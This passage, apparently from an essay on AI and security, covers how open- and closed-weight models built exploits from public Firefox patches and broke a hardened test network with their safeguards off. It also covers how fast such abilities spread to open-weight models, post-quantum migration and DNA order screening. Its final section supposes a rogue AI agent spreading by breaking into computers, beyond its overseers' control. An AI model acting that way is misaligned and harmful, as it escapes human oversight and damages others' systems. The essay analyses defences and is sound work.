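Patches also create a danger, because they show attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can see some patches before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 had used these patches to build its attacks on six Firefox releases. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

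Linux.org.ru, a Russian technology site, reports that Mozilla closed the hole on 27 October after the researchers warned it. It adds that the same approach failed on Google's Chrome browser even after the researchers spent about $100,000. This shows that a cheap attack on one product may not work on a similar one, though a better model might still succeed against Chrome.

Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows. Software makers therefore had a specific warning during the buffer, yet in October the delay between publishing a Firefox repair and shipping it was still long enough to exploit. Mozilla can shorten that delay, but it can't make every user update.

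### Have attacks increased?

For most of 2026, the evidence on attacks was encouraging. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), still expected that rise to come. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that most servers use, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

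Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said attacks had become cheaper, largely because of widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the agency didn't link the rise to any one model, and attackers who buy illegal access to closed models don't need open weights.

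*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new. The victims had mostly failed to do what security specialists had recommended for years. Much of the useful preparation is therefore ordinary maintenance, which an organisation can do without access to a frontier model. Attackers may turn to newly discovered flaws once the old ones become scarce, so the flaws Mythos Preview found were still worth fixing.

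### How long until the next jump spreads?

By December, frontier models had advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with much stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up with frontier models.

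| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no human defenders were trying to stop them, and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than the institute intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. A well-defended organisation with staff watching its network should do better than the simulation did, but few organisations are that well defended.

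A simple way to estimate when a capability will spread is to add the measured lag of four to seven months to the date when each closed model appeared. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would soon release Astra and at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

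| Closed model to match | Appeared | Open-weight match, if the lag holds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January–April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |

On this extrapolation, a downloadable model could solve Zero Energy as early as January and match GPT-6.2 Astra's speed and cost by the spring or early summer. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag was "not predictive" of later jumps, and that warning applies here too. One such jump, from April 2026, reached open weights after about seven months, which makes the extrapolation more reasonable, but this is only one case. The extrapolation also assumes that developers will publish such a model, and DeepSeek could hold one back because of its new rules.

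Companies and officials have treated the remaining time as short. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Some of them sell security products, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that defenders would use. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result was to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, which costs less than buying a new product.

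### A replacement that was already waiting

Sometimes a new capability threatens something that a patch can't repair. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic methods the internet relies on, through tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in any one program. The companies promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

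In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped researchers find, one of them on a proposed method of signing digital documents. Neither affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could learn from the attacks without putting anyone at risk. By December, publication could have helped attackers.

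Withholding a method delays its spread, but for an uncertain amount of time. The two companies reached their findings separately, so a third could probably do the same, and rivals can now infer from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies acknowledge that other laboratories are advancing too.

The warning is useful because a replacement already exists. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics, which cryptographers chose to resist future quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it. According to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies support a faster switch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own switch several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

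The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for cryptographic methods that resist quantum computers in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Nobody could have fit those eight years of public testing into a few months after an alarm. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already switching to new methods. Preparation for quantum computers turned out to help against AI too.

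Even so, the margin is small. If open-weight models gained the same ability four to seven months after the announcement, they would have it between April and July 2027, just as the two companies expect to finish switching. This guess is much rougher than the one for Zero Energy, because the models that found the weaknesses are unreleased and nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in code-breaking. If the weaknesses let an attacker read messages, switching also can't protect those already recorded.

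### Checking orders for DNA

Turning a biological design into an organism usually requires buying DNA, so sellers can screen orders. They can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is and why they want it. This screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it keeps some value after a capability has spread.

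Most companies that sell made-to-order DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen both orders and customers. Stewart explains in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that membership is voluntary and some companies haven't joined. Rules also differ between countries, so a customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't screen.

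The United States has relied on its power as a funder. Executive orders from both President Biden and President Trump made federal research money conditional on buying from companies that screen. But sellers can still choose whether to screen a hobbyist who pays with personal money. The NIH guidelines of 1976 had a similar gap, because they did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

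Progress has been slow, even though scientists recognised the danger early. Researchers first made a virus, poliovirus, from synthetic DNA in 2002. The companies formed their consortium in 2009, and Biden's order came in October 2023, 21 years after the poliovirus work. In late 2025 Stewart was still calling for a law requiring screening, and judged that governments were not on track to finish before high-risk AI models became widely available.

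Better screening would be only a partial defence. It produces many false alarms, which cost money to review, and a list of known pathogens may not include a new one. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, and so would not need an outside seller. But screening can improve along with the threat. Stewart cites a study suggesting that updated tools could catch most of the sequences that current AI programs can disguise.

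Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models able to help beginners make known pathogens. The trial that found little benefit from mid-2025 models in a real laboratory suggests that the danger was less close, at least for most beginners, and that governments had some extra time. They could use it to make screening orders a legal duty, which would be cheap compared with vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and disease monitoring. Toner also recommends those measures, which would still help if someone got past the screening.

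### Does defence cost too much?

Defenders have to close every way into a system because attackers need only one. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks a computer during an attack, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the machines its patients depend on.

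Software does have an advantage here, because a patch, like a model, is a file. One Firefox patch can protect about 200 million users, and once they install it, the attack that cost $1,000 to build no longer works on them. Defence is therefore cheapest where updates are automatic, and most expensive for organisations with old equipment that they can't easily update or replace. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, so part of the cost is maintenance they have put off for years.

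Making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing an automatic software update, and a stockpile has to cover many people even if only one person attacks. These differences support spending more on checkpoints such as DNA screening, and delaying the release of dangerous biological capabilities for longer than that of cyber capabilities.

### Can institutions keep up?

A single buffer may be long enough while a series of them is not. If a new dangerous ability appears every m months and an institution takes T months to adapt to each, the number of adaptations in progress at once is, on average:

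adaptations in progress = T ÷ m

The large cyber jumps of 2026 came in April and September, about five months apart. If jumps kept coming at that pace, an institution that needs two years to respond to each would be working on almost five responses at once. Toner admits that this could overwhelm the strategy, and writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

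Some defences, such as backups, automatic updates and connecting fewer systems to the internet, work against many abilities, so an institution doesn't have to start again with each new model. They may still fail against the newest models, since Zero Energy followed many established security practices. But they raise the level of ability an attacker needs, which gives the defender more time before a downloadable model reaches that level.

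Institutions could also start earlier, but forecasts have been poor. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", and Z.ai didn't foresee how quickly GLM-5.3's cyber ability would grow. Sometimes there may be no buffer at all, because, as Toner points out, a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at attacking computers. GLM-5.3 was close to such a case, because all of its improvement came from further training of a base model that was already public.

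### Why loss of control is harder to prepare for

Defenders can prepare for misuse by studying a dangerous ability while attackers still lack it. Loss of control may leave no such interval, because the first dangerous system may be the frontier model itself, inside the company that built it. The company might also be relying on that model for its defence. Toner leaves loss of control out of the argument for buffers because people have no comparable experience to draw on.

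Bernardi and colleagues are more hopeful and include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples of problems that society can adapt to. Some preparation against criminals would clearly help against rogue AI too. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers has to get past the same patches and access limits as a criminal, and backups help to restore a system whoever damaged it. These measures help most against agents whose abilities defenders have already seen. Defenders would know much less about what to prepare for if a system could find weaknesses that no person or earlier model had found.
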